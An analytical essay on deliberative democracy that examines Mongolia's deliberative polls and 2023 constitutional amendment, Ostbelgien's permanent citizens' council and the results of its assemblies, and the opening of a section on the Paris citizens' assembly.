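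Before 2019 so many members of parliament were also ministers that parliament could hardly hold the government to account, and Ganbaatar describes the limit on ministers holding seats as widely welcomed. After parliament removed the limit, the prime minister raised the number of ministers with seats from four to 13 (14 by another count). Participants in the 2017 poll had considered whether such a limit should exist, but parliament was not required to consult citizens again before abolishing it.

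At the same time, parliament barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing any constitutional amendment, so a citizen who believed parliament had skipped a required poll would now have even less chance of stopping the amendment in court.

### The poll of February 2023

Preparations for the second national poll were more open than in 2017. Odonkhuu's *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?* describes a research conference with 120 participants and a national meeting of 630 people that produced 358 proposals. The Deliberative Council, which now had 11 members, received nearly 1,100 suggestions, about 600 from experts and close to 500 submitted online by the public and organisations.

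The council drafted 57 questions from this material and took them to parliament's Standing Committee on State Structure, which recommended asking fewer questions, rewording some, and adding one about a complete revision of the constitution. After also hearing from civil society, the council settled on 22 questions under four themes: civil and political rights, parliamentary democracy, the economy, and social issues. Outsiders could thus suggest topics in 2023, but politicians still influenced the wording.

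The first interviews, with 1,570 people, began on 26 January. About 800 of them met in the State Palace on 14 and 15 February. Odonkhuu gives the number as 795, and the State Great Khural's *We are awaiting what political and social questions will be answered by* gives both 801 and 807. The participants discussed the questions in groups of about 15 and put their own questions to experts on live television.

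Critics complained that the questions were not public. Parliament replied that respondents might change their opinions if they heard other people's beforehand. That is a sensible reason to keep the questions secret until the first interviews are over. But the secrecy meant that nobody outside the process could object to the wording in time, and one question was later disputed.

According to CDDRL, 82 per cent of participants with an opinion supported a larger parliament, and 71 per cent supported a mixed electoral system, in which voters elect some members in districts and others from party lists. Both figures exclude participants who took no side. If a fifth had taken no side on the size of parliament, for example, the 82 per cent would be about 66 per cent of all participants.

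Odonkhuu doubts that the participants endorsed a larger parliament. He says they supported strengthening representative democracy by increasing parliament's capacity to represent citizens, and the authorities took this to mean more members. It could equally have meant more women and young people in parliament, less influence for money, or votes for Mongolians living abroad. CDDRL's summary refers to expanding parliament "to increase its capacity to represent the public", so the two accounts probably concern the same question. If Odonkhuu has the wording right, the 82 per cent supported better representation but may not have chosen a larger parliament as the way to achieve it.

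The support for a mixed system is clearer, but introducing one did not necessarily require a constitutional amendment. In June 2022 the Constitutional Court abandoned its earlier view that proportional representation was unconstitutional, so parliament could have done this by ordinary law from then on.

In other answers, however, Odonkhuu reports that most participants opposed both frequent changes to the constitution and a complete revision. They wanted parliament to first pass the laws needed to carry out the 2019 amendments. At that time, it had not passed 15 of the 30.

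### The amendment of May 2023

The Deliberative Council delivered 22 recommendations, four of them on the constitution, on 17 February, two days after the poll. The prime minister set up a working group in March. Its first draft, in April, would have doubled parliament from 76 to 152 members, half of them elected by proportional representation. The draft also contained five clauses on the Constitutional Court, mainly to make it more independent, and would have removed a 2019 rule that a new party needs the support of one per cent of voters.

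The draft that the government submitted on 3 May kept only the clauses on parliament's size and election. The prime minister said that the public had not debated the court clauses enough, although Odonkhuu points out that similar clauses were part of the discussions in 2019. The rule on new parties stayed unchanged because parliament may not amend the same matter twice within eight years. Parliament had allowed itself to ignore that restriction in August 2022, when it deleted the limit on ministers.

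Between the first and second readings, more than 62,000 people attended meetings that members of parliament held in their constituencies. The reaction led parliament to reduce the proposed number of seats to 126, which the leader of the Democratic Party also favoured. His party also proposed the final division of seats. The State Great Khural's *Amendment to the Constitution of Mongolia* (2023) provides for one chamber, with 78 members elected by majority vote and 48 by proportional representation. On 31 May, 66 of the 68 members present voted for it. The poll had supported the general direction of the changes, but the numbers came from the constituency meetings and from negotiation between parties.

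The ruling party won 68 of the 126 seats in 2024, in the first election under the new rules, according to preliminary results in The Diplomat's *Mongolia's Democracy in Action* (2024). It had won 62 of 76 in 2020. When it designed the polls of 2017 and 2023, the party had enough seats to change the constitution alone. An amendment now needs 95 votes, so the party must win support from other parties, which may restrain it more than the duty to hold a poll did.

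### Where a poll changed the outcome

Politicians were already considering most of what parliament later adopted before the first of the two polls. An opposition lawyer quoted in The Himalayan Times' *Mongolia amends constitution in bid to end political instability* said that constitutional changes had been under discussion since 2010, mainly to strengthen parliamentary government. In 2017, participants supported the prime minister's power over the cabinet, a plan that parliament had put to them.

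The 2023 poll is an even clearer case of a poll confirming existing plans. In June 2022, eight months before the poll, 21 of Mongolia's 36 registered parties signed a declaration that included a larger parliament and a mixed electoral system. In August parliament ordered the government to draft amendments on both by the end of the year. The poll probably made the changes easier to defend, but they otherwise resulted from cross-party agreement. Participants also asked parliament to implement the last amendments before making new ones. This request was unwelcome, and parliament passed a new amendment within four months.

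The participants may have helped prevent a complete revision of the constitution. In January 2023 the prime minister said he was open to anything from no amendment to drastic change, and after the poll the government pursued only limited changes. But parliament had already leaned towards limited changes in a resolution of June 2022, so the poll was at most one reason among several.

Support for a second chamber fell from 61 to 30 per cent, but the proposal's failure is weaker evidence of the poll's influence than that drop suggests. The proposal's main supporters belonged to a party with nine seats, and it could not have passed without the ruling party's votes. The poll gave the ruling party a good reason to refuse, but the party could have blocked the proposal without one.

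The ruling party favoured electing the president indirectly and had enough votes in 2017 to adopt the change, but dropped it after the participants failed to support it. Bayarlkhagva (2022), in *constitutional amendments in Mongolia*, reported that it was among the proposals for the next round of amendments and suspected that abolishing direct elections was their real purpose. Parliament again left it out in 2023. In this case the poll probably did help to stop the change, although how much is uncertain, because the party also lost the 2017 presidential election and a long delay followed. Deliberation contributed little to the result, because only 36 per cent had supported the idea in the first interviews, and an ordinary opinion poll would have shown the same lack of support.

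## Ostbelgien's procedure: a permanent citizens' council that sets the agenda

In Ostbelgien, a permanent citizens' council of 24 residents chosen by lot picks the subjects for citizens' assemblies and checks whether politicians carry out the recommendations they have accepted. The regional parliament passed the rules as a 15-article decree on 25 February 2019. In Mongolia, by contrast, parliament chose the topics of the 2017 poll and interpreted the answers itself.

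*Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament* (Niessen and Reuchamps, 2020) reports that Ostbelgien had 77,185 inhabitants in nine mostly rural municipalities. The area belonged to Germany until the Treaty of Versailles gave it to Belgium in 1919. It is now a self-governing part of the Belgian federation, with its own government and legislature, the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft. The parliament defines a decree as a decision with the force of law. Its decrees apply only in the German-speaking Community, and it can amend the decree on citizens' dialogue like any other.

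### How politicians and G1000 designed the model

Parliament first tried sortition on a small scale in September 2017, when 20 residents chosen by lot discussed childcare. The organisers had trouble finding participants, and some recommendations were hard to reconcile with existing government plans, but both politicians and participants thought the experiment had gone well.

Later that year the head of the regional government, Oliver Paasch, met David Van Reybrouck, whose book *Against Elections* argues for choosing members of some political institutions by lot. Van Reybrouck co-founded G1000, a Belgian organisation that grew out of a national citizens' deliberation in 2011. Parliament asked G1000 for a permanent model, and G1000 brought together 14 experts. They interviewed the leaders of all six parliamentary groups and worked for three days in Eupen in July 2018.

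G1000's *Proposal for a model of permanent citizen involvement in the policy-making* (2018) set out the experts' plan for a permanent council to choose subjects, temporary assemblies to write recommendations, and a small secretariat to support both. The experts separated the council from the assemblies so that the same people would not both set the agenda and decide what to recommend.

Two parties had doubts. The Christian democratic CSP, the largest party in the Community, thought the plan made citizen participation too institutional. Vivant, an anti-establishment party, thought the plan too weak because it did not guarantee that politicians would act on the recommendations. The other four parties tabled the decree without them. On the day of the vote, Schmitz (2019), in *Wenn ostbelgische Bürger Politik machen*, still predicted only broad approval. But at a press conference that afternoon,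 both parties surprised the sponsors by backing the decree. Vivant Ostbelgien (2019) told parliament that the permanent dialogue was a sensible idea in principle. The party abstained on some articles and opposed others, but the final vote was unanimous.

The official justification was that public trust in political decisions had fallen. Niessen and Reuchamps give 12 reasons for the decree's success, and the most persuasive is the regional election due three months later. All six parties had helped develop the plan, so each could claim credit for it, and a party that voted against it would have had to explain to voters why it opposed giving citizens a say. The sponsors also wanted Ostbelgien to be the first region with such a system. Niessen and Reuchamps acknowledge that residents had not asked for one, and that politicians and experts designed it without them. Both belonged to the expert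 group, which makes this admission more credible than their praise for the result.

The sponsors also avoided consulting the Council of State, which advises on whether draft laws are constitutional, because they feared its opinion would end the project. Clarenne (2023), in *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht*, explains that they did not have to consult it because members of parliament tabled the decree.

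### How a subject reaches an assembly

Under Article 7 §2, a resident who wants a citizens' assembly on a subject, such as a shortage of trainee teachers, needs the signatures of 100 registered residents. Two members of the Citizens' Council, the government, or any group in parliament can also propose a subject, but the government and each parliamentary group may make only three proposals a year. Every proposal has to explain the subject and why it suits an assembly.

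Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* describes a looser rule, under which any citizen can submit a subject. This is closer to how the first call for subjects worked in 2019. The Council invited suggestions from the public, published them online and gave residents until 21 November to support up to three each, so people could seek support for an idea after submitting it. The experts had recommended the threshold of 100 signatures because Madrid's website for citizens' proposals had collected about 6,000, most of them poorly prepared. They also advised the organisers to stop counting at 100 so that the signatures would not become a popularity contest, and the Council can choose a subject with 100 signatures over one with 1,000.

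A subject normally has to fall within the Community's powers, although the Presidium, which manages the parliament's business, can approve exceptions. It must not conflict with human rights. The Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft's *Themenaufruf*, which explains the rules to residents, adds that a subject should be a problem with several possible solutions, not a yes-or-no or either-or question. "How can we attract more teachers?" would qualify, but "Should we pay teachers more?" would not.

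The Council chooses subjects for the next 12 months after parliament has debated the government's declaration at the start of its annual session (Article 7 §1). The experts proposed this order so that the Council would know the government's plans and not pick a subject that ministers were about to deal with. The 2017 childcare assembly had faced a similar problem.

After choosing the subject, the Council writes the exact question. At least 16 of its 24 members must be present for this decision (Article 7 §3). They try to reach consensus, and if they can't, they need a two-thirds majority of those present, so as few as 11 members can decide what an assembly will discuss. If they fall short, they postpone the decision to the next meeting.

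### How an assembly forms and reaches a recommendation

The Council must convene one to three assemblies each calendar year, but none in the six months before a regional election (Article 3 §1). Each assembly has 25 to 50 members. The permanent secretary, an employee of parliament, obtains lists of residents from the municipalities and draws names by lot, balancing the group by gender, age, place of residence and social background.

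Article 3 does not specify the steps of the draw. To find ordinary residents for the first Council in 2019, the secretary used the usual two stages, writing to 1,000 people and then drawing from the 115 who accepted. That acceptance rate of 11.5 per cent was higher than Madrid's and higher than the average of about 5 per cent that Niessen and Reuchamps give for such bodies.

Members must be at least 16 and appear in the population register or the register of foreigners. An assembly can therefore include teenagers and foreign residents who cannot vote for the parliament they are advising. The experts had left the questions of age and nationality to the politicians, and parliament chose the more inclusive option on both. It excluded people who have lost their voting rights, as well as judges, mayors, members of parliament and many other office-holders. The Council can also exclude someone with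 an unusually large personal interest in the subject, such as the owner of a company that would profit from a particular recommendation. It must give its reasons, and the person can appeal to the Presidium (Article 3 §4).

Under Article 8, the Council organises each assembly. It sets the dates, programme and budget, appoints the moderators, and chooses the experts and interest groups the assembly will hear. It also sets up an advisory group to collect the briefing material. G1000 recommended that this group consist of six to eight knowledgeable people with complementary views, but the decree does not specify who should belong to it.

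The choice of experts can easily bias the result. Ostbelgien gives citizens control over it, whereas in Mongolia a committee appointed by parliament nominates the experts. But citizens may make little use of this control. The permanent secretary drafts the proposals on which the Council decides, and Council members, who usually meet once a month, will often have little reason or time to prepare an alternative.

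According to a press release from the Parlament der Deutschsprachigen Gemeinschaft, an assembly meets on about five Saturdays, two weeks apart, from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. Members need no prior knowledge of the subject.

The assembly tries to agree on its recommendations by consensus. If several attempts fail, it can adopt a recommendation by a four-fifths majority, provided that four-fifths of its members are present (Article 3 §5). In an assembly of 50, at least 40 members would have to attend. If the majority is counted among those present, 32 of those 40 would have to vote in favour. Outvoted members can attach their reasons to the decision. The high threshold makes it hard for politicians to dismiss a recommendation as the work of a faction, but it also favours proposals that few people object to.

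### What parliament has to do in response

The assembly sends its recommendations to the Presidium, which passes them to the parliamentary committee responsible for the subject. Article 9 then requires two public meetings. At the first, a delegation from the assembly presents the recommendations and discusses them with the committee and the responsible ministers. All assembly members are invited. The committee and the ministers then prepare an opinion stating whether and how they will implement each recommendation, with separate reasons for each one they reject. The committee discusses this opinion with the assembly at the second meeting.

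Under Article 10, politicians report on their progress at a third public meeting, held within a year of the second. The committee can schedule more meetings if necessary. In the meantime, the permanent secretary sends the Council regular reports, and the Council can pass the information on to the former members of the assembly. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Das Ostbelgische Modell* estimates that a complete process, from choosing a subject to monitoring the results, can take almost two years.

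Neither article sets a deadline for the first two meetings or for the opinion, so a committee that disliked the recommendations on teachers could delay them for months without breaking the decree. The Brussels rules do set a deadline. Carnegie UK states that parliament must hold two debates within a year of an assembly's report, but under the 2019 decree the year begins only after the second committee meeting.

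The Council's power to monitor the response is also limited. Article 10 makes it responsible for following up the recommendations that the committee has agreed to implement. Once the committee has rejected a recommendation and given a reason, the Council has no further legal role in it. If the reason is that the government has other priorities, neither the Council nor the assembly can demand a better one. They can object at the second public meeting, which local journalists can report on, and that is probably the most effective sanction in the decree.

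The experts had offered parliament three levels of commitment. The lowest was a committee discussion and a written response to each recommendation, with reasons for any rejection. The next added a public session with the assembly. At the highest level, which G1000 preferred, parliament's lawyers would help the assembly turn any recommendation with enough support into a draft decree, and parliament would have to vote on it. The experts suggested a support threshold of 80 per cent for the first two years.

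Parliament settled on something close to the middle level and added the meeting on implementation. It also kept the figure of 80 per cent, which in G1000's preferred plan was the support that would have been enough to force a vote in parliament. Under the decree, an assembly that fails to reach consensus needs that much support to make a recommendation, which then leads only to an opinion from a committee.

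The decree does not commit parliament to implementing the assemblies' recommendations, although G1000 (2019) announced the day after the vote that parliament had made this commitment. Residents chosen by lot cannot introduce, amend or vote on a bill. They cannot delay one either, so parliament could pass a law on teacher training while an assembly was still discussing the subject. Clarenne points out that the process runs separately from the legislative procedure. The drafters believed that the Belgian constitution ruled out anything stronger.

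Ostbelgien's decree provides the first three of the six powers that a law can give a citizens' body: a duty to convene, power over the agenda and a duty to respond. In 2020, before the first assembly had finished its work, Niessen and Reuchamps predicted that politicians would rarely ignore a recommendation, because a permanent and well-publicised body would put them under pressure to act.

### The Council's members, staff and money

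Members of the Citizens' Council are again drawn by lot, this time from earlier assemblies, and serve for 18 months. Every six months a third of them leave and eight new members replace them (Article 4 §1). The experts wanted members who had taken part in an assembly, so that they could judge the preparations for the next one without relying on staff. The experts had proposed one-year terms because they feared that with longer terms, members would start to behave like elected politicians and fewer residents would agree to serve.

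Recruiting from former assembly members also has a drawback. Everyone on the Council has volunteered twice, first for an assembly and then for the Council, so its members are probably more interested in public affairs than an assembly's. The decree requires a balance of age, gender and background in the draw for an assembly but not in the draw for the Council. The only similar rule for the Council is that a man and a woman must alternate as president every six months.

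Since there were no former assembly members in 2019, Article 14 set special rules for the first Council, which met on 16 September. Each of the six parliamentary groups appointed one member, and these appointees were the first to leave. Another six members came from the 2017 childcare discussion, and the other 12 from the general population.

Parliament has more control over the secretariat than over any other part of the system. The experts wanted a neutral permanent secretary, perhaps employed in the office of the ombudsperson, who deals with complaints about the administration, and they wanted the Council to help choose the secretary. Under Article 5, the head of parliament's administration chooses the secretary from its staff. The Council supervises the secretary and can give instructions, but has no say in the appointment.

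Parliament also controls the budget. The secretary drafts it and the Council adopts it, but the Presidium has to approve it (Article 12). The 2019 budget was 90,000 euros. G1000 had estimated that, if each participant was paid 100 euros a day, the Council and one small assembly would cost about 72,000 euros a year, and the Council and two assemblies about 100,000, not counting the secretariat. By that estimate, the 2019 budget would pay for one assembly in a full year but not two. Politicians who found the assemblies inconvenient could refuse to pay for more than the legal minimum of one a year, but they would have to amend the decree to go below it.

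Assembly and Council members receive the same pay, which rises with the cost of living. The 2019 rate was 64 euros for a meeting of up to four hours and 128 euros for a longer one, such as a full Saturday at an assembly, plus travel costs.

### Changes to the decree

Parliament amended the decree about five years after adopting it, again with every group's agreement. According to Pesch, a journalist at the regional broadcaster BRF, one change aligned the length of Council terms with the assemblies. The original timetable required 16 new Council members a year. In a year with only one 25-person assembly, almost two-thirds of its members would have had to join the Council unless members of earlier assemblies were still willing to serve. This may be why parliament changed the terms, although Pesch does not give a reason.

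Another change lets the Presidium propose subjects too, and Pesch adds that the Council will be able to choose from three proposals. This probably means that the Presidium must offer three subjects whenever it uses its new right, and that the Council can still prefer a subject from residents or its own members. Pesch describes the amendments as improvements and legal adjustments and reports no change to the residents' right to make proposals. Carnegie UK, in a summary written after the amendment, still states that any citizen can submit a subject. If the Council instead had to pick one of the Presidium's three subjects, politicians would have taken back much of the control over the agenda that they gave away in 2019.

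## What Ostbelgien's council has achieved since 2019

By the end of 2025, Ostbelgien's Citizens' Council had convened seven assemblies, about one a year. The process survived a pandemic in its first months and a change of government after the 2024 regional elections. Madrid's City Observatory, by contrast, lasted less than a year after the city's government changed. In *The Ostbelgien Model: five years on*, Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) say the Ostbelgien process survived because its decree makes the assemblies compulsory whoever governs. They consider the citizens' bodies in Brussels and Wallonia less secure.

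### The seven assemblies

Carnegie UK counts six assemblies, but a seventh set of recommendations, on life in old age, reached the Parliament of the German-speaking Community in December 2025, according to its committee agendas. In the table below, the responses to the first two assemblies come from *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024). The number of ideas on housing comes from *45 ideas on the future of housing* (2022), and the timing of the fourth and fifth assemblies from Euractiv's *Democrația deliberativă în estul Belgiei*. A dash marks a missing figure.

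| Subject | Dates | Members | Recommendations | Parliament's response | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Care | Began March 2020, resumed September 2020 | – | 14 | 2 accepted unchanged, 7 accepted with changes, 4 already existed, 1 refused | Councils of residents and relatives in care homes; funding for future nurses |
| 2. Inclusive education | Follow-up ended autumn 2022 | – | 31 | 6 accepted unchanged, 11 accepted with changes, 5 already existed, 9 refused | Three recommendations on public communication |
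| 3. Housing | October 2021 to February 2022 | 30 | 45 "ideas" | – | Easier access to low-income housing |
| 4. Digital participation | Before July 2023 | – | – | – | Possibly the school smartphone ban |
| 5. Migration and integration | Under way in July 2023 | – | – | – | – |
| 6. Pupils' emotional skills | Recommendations November 2024 | – | – | Final report adopted March 2026 | – |
| 7. Life in old age | Recommendations December 2025 | – | – | Committee opinions under discussion May 2026 | – |

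A final report records what politicians did with each recommendation, including those they turned down. Parliament can therefore adopt a report, as it did in the sixth case, without having accepted the recommendations.

### How many recommendations parliament accepted

Politicians accepted 8 of the first two assemblies' 45 recommendations unchanged and 18 with changes, said that 9 already existed, and refused 10. Gebauer and colleagues classified these responses using parliament's final reports of 2022, with two people coding each recommendation independently. The team had also attended the assemblies and the follow-up meetings.

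The acceptance rate is therefore 18 per cent if it covers only unchanged recommendations, 58 per cent if it includes changed ones, and 78 per cent if it includes every recommendation that politicians did not refuse. The last figure makes parliament look more responsive than it was, because it counts the nine recommendations for things that already existed. In six of those cases, politicians conceded that residents had trouble finding or using the service and agreed to improve that. They saw no need to act on the other three, which included recommendations on self-help groups and inclusion in early childhood education.

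In seven of the 18 changed recommendations, politicians kept the aim and altered only the means, such as which authority would be responsible. In the other 11, they changed the aim considerably, or the recommendation merely inspired a different policy. Those 11 are about a quarter of the 45 recommendations in the article's table, so the table does not support the article's claim that politicians often changed the purpose of a majority of recommendations.

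Parliament refused one of the 14 recommendations on care and nine of the 31 on inclusive education. The evaluators attribute the difference mainly to the pandemic, which interrupted the second assembly several times. Some of its working groups lost members, and the assembly discussed few recommendations together. Members also did not want to delete each other's unfinished ideas, so they passed them on to parliament. Submitting a longer list can therefore lower an assembly's acceptance rate.

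These figures measure political support. The evaluators did not count how many recommendations were implemented because too little time had passed, but they report that the government fully carried out three on communicating with the public. Other recommendations matched reforms that were already under way, so they may be carried out in full without having changed anything. For example, politicians accepted a proposal to include inclusive education in teacher training, but noted that it fitted both current education reforms and suggestions from the OECD.

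### Two recommendations that led somewhere, and one that did not

The first recommendation on care was about training nurses and other carers. Members thought Ostbelgien could not compete with neighbouring Germany, where trainees earn a wage and do not need to go to university. They asked for several training routes that students could easily switch between. Parliament and the government agreed there was a problem, but replied that the Community could not act without consulting Belgium's Flemish and French-speaking Communities, and that the plan might lower the quality of training. They proposed instead to make entry easier for students who already had a vocational qualification in care.

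At the end of the follow-up, Pesch reported that the government was also preparing grants that might keep nurses in the region. He listed these grants among the assembly's recommendations still in progress. Carnegie UK now includes new funding for young people entering nursing among the model's results, but gives no amount. The assembly seems to have obtained money for trainees, but not the new training system it had put first.

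The clearest legal result is a rule that care homes must set up a council of residents and relatives, which Pesch lists as already carried out. Carnegie UK says relatives sit on the homes' boards, which would give them considerably more power. Pesch is probably right, because he was reporting on the parliamentary session where politicians accounted for the results. Politicians also liked a related request, that residents share in decisions about how their homes are run, but limited it to future projects so that existing homes would not have to reorganise.

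Parliament refused recommendation 11 on care, which asked for easier access to people's individual records, saying that the Community has no power over the matter. According to Gebauer and colleagues, nobody had told the assembly what the Community's powers in this field were, so its members spent time on a proposal that parliament could not lawfully adopt. In most refusals on inclusive education, politicians instead thought that broader recommendations already covered the proposal, or that it was symbolic and not a task for public authorities, as with suggestions for themed days on inclusion.

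The best-known result may be a ban on smartphones in schools. According to Carnegie UK, an assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total one, and a total ban took effect in 2025. Carnegie UK does not name the assembly, which was most likely the one on digital participation. Many other governments restricted phones in schools during the same years, so Ostbelgien might have done so without advice from citizens.

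### Who takes part and who stays

The International Observatory on Participatory Democracy says that 10 per cent of people who are invited accept, but does not explain how it arrived at the figure. The figure is close to the 11.5 per cent who accepted in the 2019 draw for the first Council. Neither figure shows whether people became more or less willing to accept once the process was no longer new.

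Keeping members has been difficult too. For the third assembly, the organisers drew 30 people instead of the minimum of 25 because too many had left the first two. *Beobachtungsbericht zur dritten Bürgerversammlung des Permanenten Bürgerdialogs in Ostbelgien* (Gebauer, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) records attendance of 27, 26, 23, 17, 21 and 18 at the assembly's six meetings. Fewer people dropped out for good than in the earlier assemblies, and many who missed a meeting because of illness or other commitments came back. But a working group on the role of the municipalities ran out of members and wrote no recommendations of its own.

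Low attendance can also prevent an assembly from voting. If an assembly cannot reach consensus, it may vote only when four-fifths of its members are present, which is 24 of 30. Fewer than 24 members attended each of the housing assembly's last four meetings. Unless enough members had formally resigned, it could not have held a valid vote at those meetings, and a determined minority could have blocked any recommendation. The observers found the discussions very consensual, so the problem did not arise.

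In 2023 Euractiv reported that young people and members of marginalised groups were under-represented in both the assemblies and the Council. Karl-Heinz Lambertz, a former president of the parliament, said the Council would always struggle to reach people already disengaged from politics. The housing assembly did include several members from migrant families, one of whom followed the discussion with a translation app. Some of these members were visibly uncomfortable when others repeatedly suggested that immigrants had an advantage in getting social housing. The observers recommended agreeing on rules of conduct at the start and letting members with little German bring someone to translate, as Brussels does.

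The group becomes less representative after the assembly ends. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics* (Junius 2025) reports that the members who still come to parliament to discuss the recommendations are mostly older, highly educated men. One participant said that "life goes on" and that they were happy for the usual few to represent the rest. The organisers balance each assembly by age and background, but parliament's duty to respond begins only after the assembly ends, and by then politicians are mainly answering a small group of enthusiasts.

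### Who runs the process in practice

Junius interviewed 17 people between March and May 2023: ten assembly participants, four Council members, two of the model's designers and one employee of the parliamentary administration. This was a convenience sample, so the interviews cannot show how common an opinion is. They are more informative about how the bodies work together.

The Council formally selects the experts and moderators, but the permanent secretariat draws up the list of experts, and the Council has always approved it. One Council member explained that members receive only a small payment and do not want to do most of the work themselves, and added that the Council would find it hard to notice if the secretariat manipulated the list. A secretariat employee admitted to sometimes feeling uncomfortable about how much subtle power the secretariat had. Junius found no sign that the secretariat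 had abused this power. Still, members have less control over the evidence than the decree suggests, and that control is one of the main differences from Mongolia's polls.

In at least one case, the organisers replaced a moderator after participants and academic observers complained that he was steering the discussion. The Council also has the right to exclude people with a conflict of interest, but it had never used it when Junius did his interviews.

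Most other evaluations come from one team at the University of Louvain that includes Niessen and Reuchamps, who helped to design the model. Reuchamps co-wrote the study of the 45 recommendations, the report on the housing assembly and the five-year review. The study's figures are not flattering, and readers can check them against parliament's reports. The review's claims that taking part gives people a feeling of belonging and that deliberative habits are becoming established in the Council call for more caution, because it gives no data for either.

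### What residents and politicians think of it

None of these evaluations surveyed residents who had not taken part, so they cannot show how many people know about the process or approve of it. Indirect evidence suggests that few people follow it closely. Junius found that the media reported widely on the launch but hardly at all on the deliberations and recommendations, even within the region. In the first call for subjects, residents submitted 23 proposals, and the Council put 13 to the public. Only two reached 100 signatures, which is about one resident in 770.

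Interview and survey statements in *Annexe IV* of a university thesis include a common local objection. One respondent wrote that everyone in such a small community is easy to reach and that people already had enough ways to be heard, and asked why another body should be added. Another in effect answered that existing channels favour individual interests, which sooner or later end up with a minister, whereas an assembly looks at a subject from the citizens' point of view.

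Participants in the housing assembly were generally impressed by the committees' responses. The team also handed out questionnaires, but the number completed fell from 21 on the first day to 12 at the fifth meeting, and people who had lost interest are probably missing from the later answers.

Politicians from all parties praise the dialogue, but with reservations. According to Pesch, José Grommes, of Oliver Paasch's party ProDG, said in the debate on migration and integration that the process was not simply a chance to make wishes and that politicians should be open about where compromise was necessary. Mechtilde Neuens, a Social Democrat who had taken part in the dialogue before she entered parliament, said that some recommendations could not be carried out at all and others would take more than a year.

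### Reforms after the first assemblies

Many early recommendations failed because members knew too little about existing policy. Elected politicians and officials did not help draft the first recommendations, and the education minister did not attend the first assembly, although much of its discussion concerned training. Their absence protected the assembly from political pressure but also meant that members learned about legal limits only after they had finished.

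The Council responded by enlarging the assemblies and giving members an information booklet. The housing assembly also sent a delegation to a parliamentary working group studying the same subject. Members found this helpful, and kept the recommendations that overlapped with the working group's or added to them. Organisers now encourage assemblies to explain their reasons for each recommendation in more detail, so that politicians can still use the idea if the exact proposal is unworkable.

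Other problems required changes to the decree. Velghe and colleagues report that parliament removed the threshold of 100 signatures because proposals rarely reached it. The first Council had chosen to consider only proposals from the public, and the only two with enough signatures became the first two subjects. Any proposal from a resident is now eligible.

Parliament also gained more influence over the agenda, as at least one subject must now come from its Presidium. The parties wanted advice on matters they expected to deal with soon, which should make the recommendations more useful to them. But the change also reserves part of the agenda for politicians, and the review recommends monitoring the extent of their influence over it.

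Staff and Council members could not organise up to three new assemblies a year while following up on recommendations from several earlier ones, so parliament changed the requirement to five assemblies per five-year term. A third of the Council's members now leave after each assembly instead of every six months.

Follow-up remains slow. According to the timeline of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community, the sixth assembly's recommendations reached the committee *Ausschuss II* on 19 November 2024, and the plenary adopted the final report more than 16 months later, on 30 March 2026, after a third public meeting on 5 February. One committee first heard the seventh assembly's recommendations on 17 December 2025 and was still dealing with the committees' opinions on 6 May 2026. Gebauer and colleagues say the first two public meetings are normally four to six weeks apart, but the housing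 assembly waited from March to July 2022. As far as the reported amendments show, the decree still sets no deadline for this stage.

The Council has taken on a larger role in the follow-up than the decree gave it. Its representatives arrange informal meetings with ministers and committee chairs, and committees invite them to discussions of implementation. This helps politicians understand what an assembly meant, though the invitations could stop under a less friendly government.

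### What the duty to respond has produced

The duty to respond has worked in the sense that politicians have answered the assemblies' recommendations one by one and in public. Parliament repeatedly replied that a policy already existed or lay outside its powers. The Council learned from these replies that assemblies needed better information, so it changed how it prepared them.

But the decree requires reasons only for a refusal, so politicians can avoid giving them by accepting a recommendation in name and changing its purpose. In the first two assemblies, they did this 11 times and refused a recommendation 10 times. The citizens' best protection is a Council that notices such changes and objects. The Council members Junius interviewed showed little interest in doing so, and one thought that politicians knew better which recommendations could work. Gebauer and colleagues could not determine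 whether politicians had selected the recommendations that suited them. There is also no comparable region without such a requirement, so nobody can tell how many of the accepted recommendations a government would have adopted anyway.

Ostbelgien's size makes its experience harder to apply elsewhere. Its parliament has 25 members for about 77,000 people, and nearly all the members have another job. Residents were used to approaching politicians informally long before the decree. The Council member who trusted politicians' judgment described them as "people like you and me", unlike those in the federal government. A duty to give reasons may be enough where ministers are likely to meet the people whose recommendations they rejected, but it may be much less effective in a country of millions.

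Most of the subjects have also been public services that every party wants to improve. Migration was the exception, and it divided parliament. Vivant's speaker said that some immigrants refused to integrate, and the Green speaker accused her of giving a false picture. The parties still agreed that they could entrust sensitive subjects to an assembly. But none of the recommendations the evaluators describe would have cost a powerful industry much money or forced the government to give up a project it considered essential. Ostbelgien's politicians have not yet had to publicly justify rejecting citizens' advice on such a decision.

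## Stronger powers elsewhere: citizen bills, referendums and voter statements

Ostbelgien's parliament has to respond to its citizens' assemblies, but it doesn't have to vote on texts written by citizens, and an assembly cannot put a rejected proposal to voters. Paris, British Columbia, Oregon and Brussels have each gone further in one respect. The Paris citizens' assembly has put a local bill before the city council, and an assembly in British Columbia sent a proposed electoral system to a referendum. In Oregon, panels of randomly chosen voters can write statements for the state's official election guide. In Brussels, citizens deliberate and vote in committee alongside members of parliament.

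### Paris: a citizens' bill on homelessness

Paris created its permanent citizens' assembly on 14 October 2021. FIDE's *The “Assemblée Citoyenne de Paris” as an institutionalized model of deliberative democracy*, written by the non-profit organisation that proposed the design, describes it as an extended version of the Ostbelgien model. Its 100 members are residents aged 16 or over, chosen by lot and replaced after about a year. Its legal basis is a framework decision of the city council, cited in Conseil de Paris' *Vœu relatif aux rues-jardins* (2024). Article 1 of the decision creates the assembly and Article 2 adopts its internal rules.

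The assembly can submit to the council either a *vœu* (a resolution that expresses a wish) or a *délibération* (a formal decision, the local equivalent of a bill). According to Assemblée citoyenne de Paris' *De nouveaux pouvoirs pour décider des Parisiennes et Parisiens* (2025), the council's rules of procedure confirm both powers. But that text is itself a draft bill, and its heading calls it a decision of the city's executive presented in the assembly's name. The executive is therefore probably the one that formally tables the bill, so the citizens need its cooperation to get it onto the agenda.

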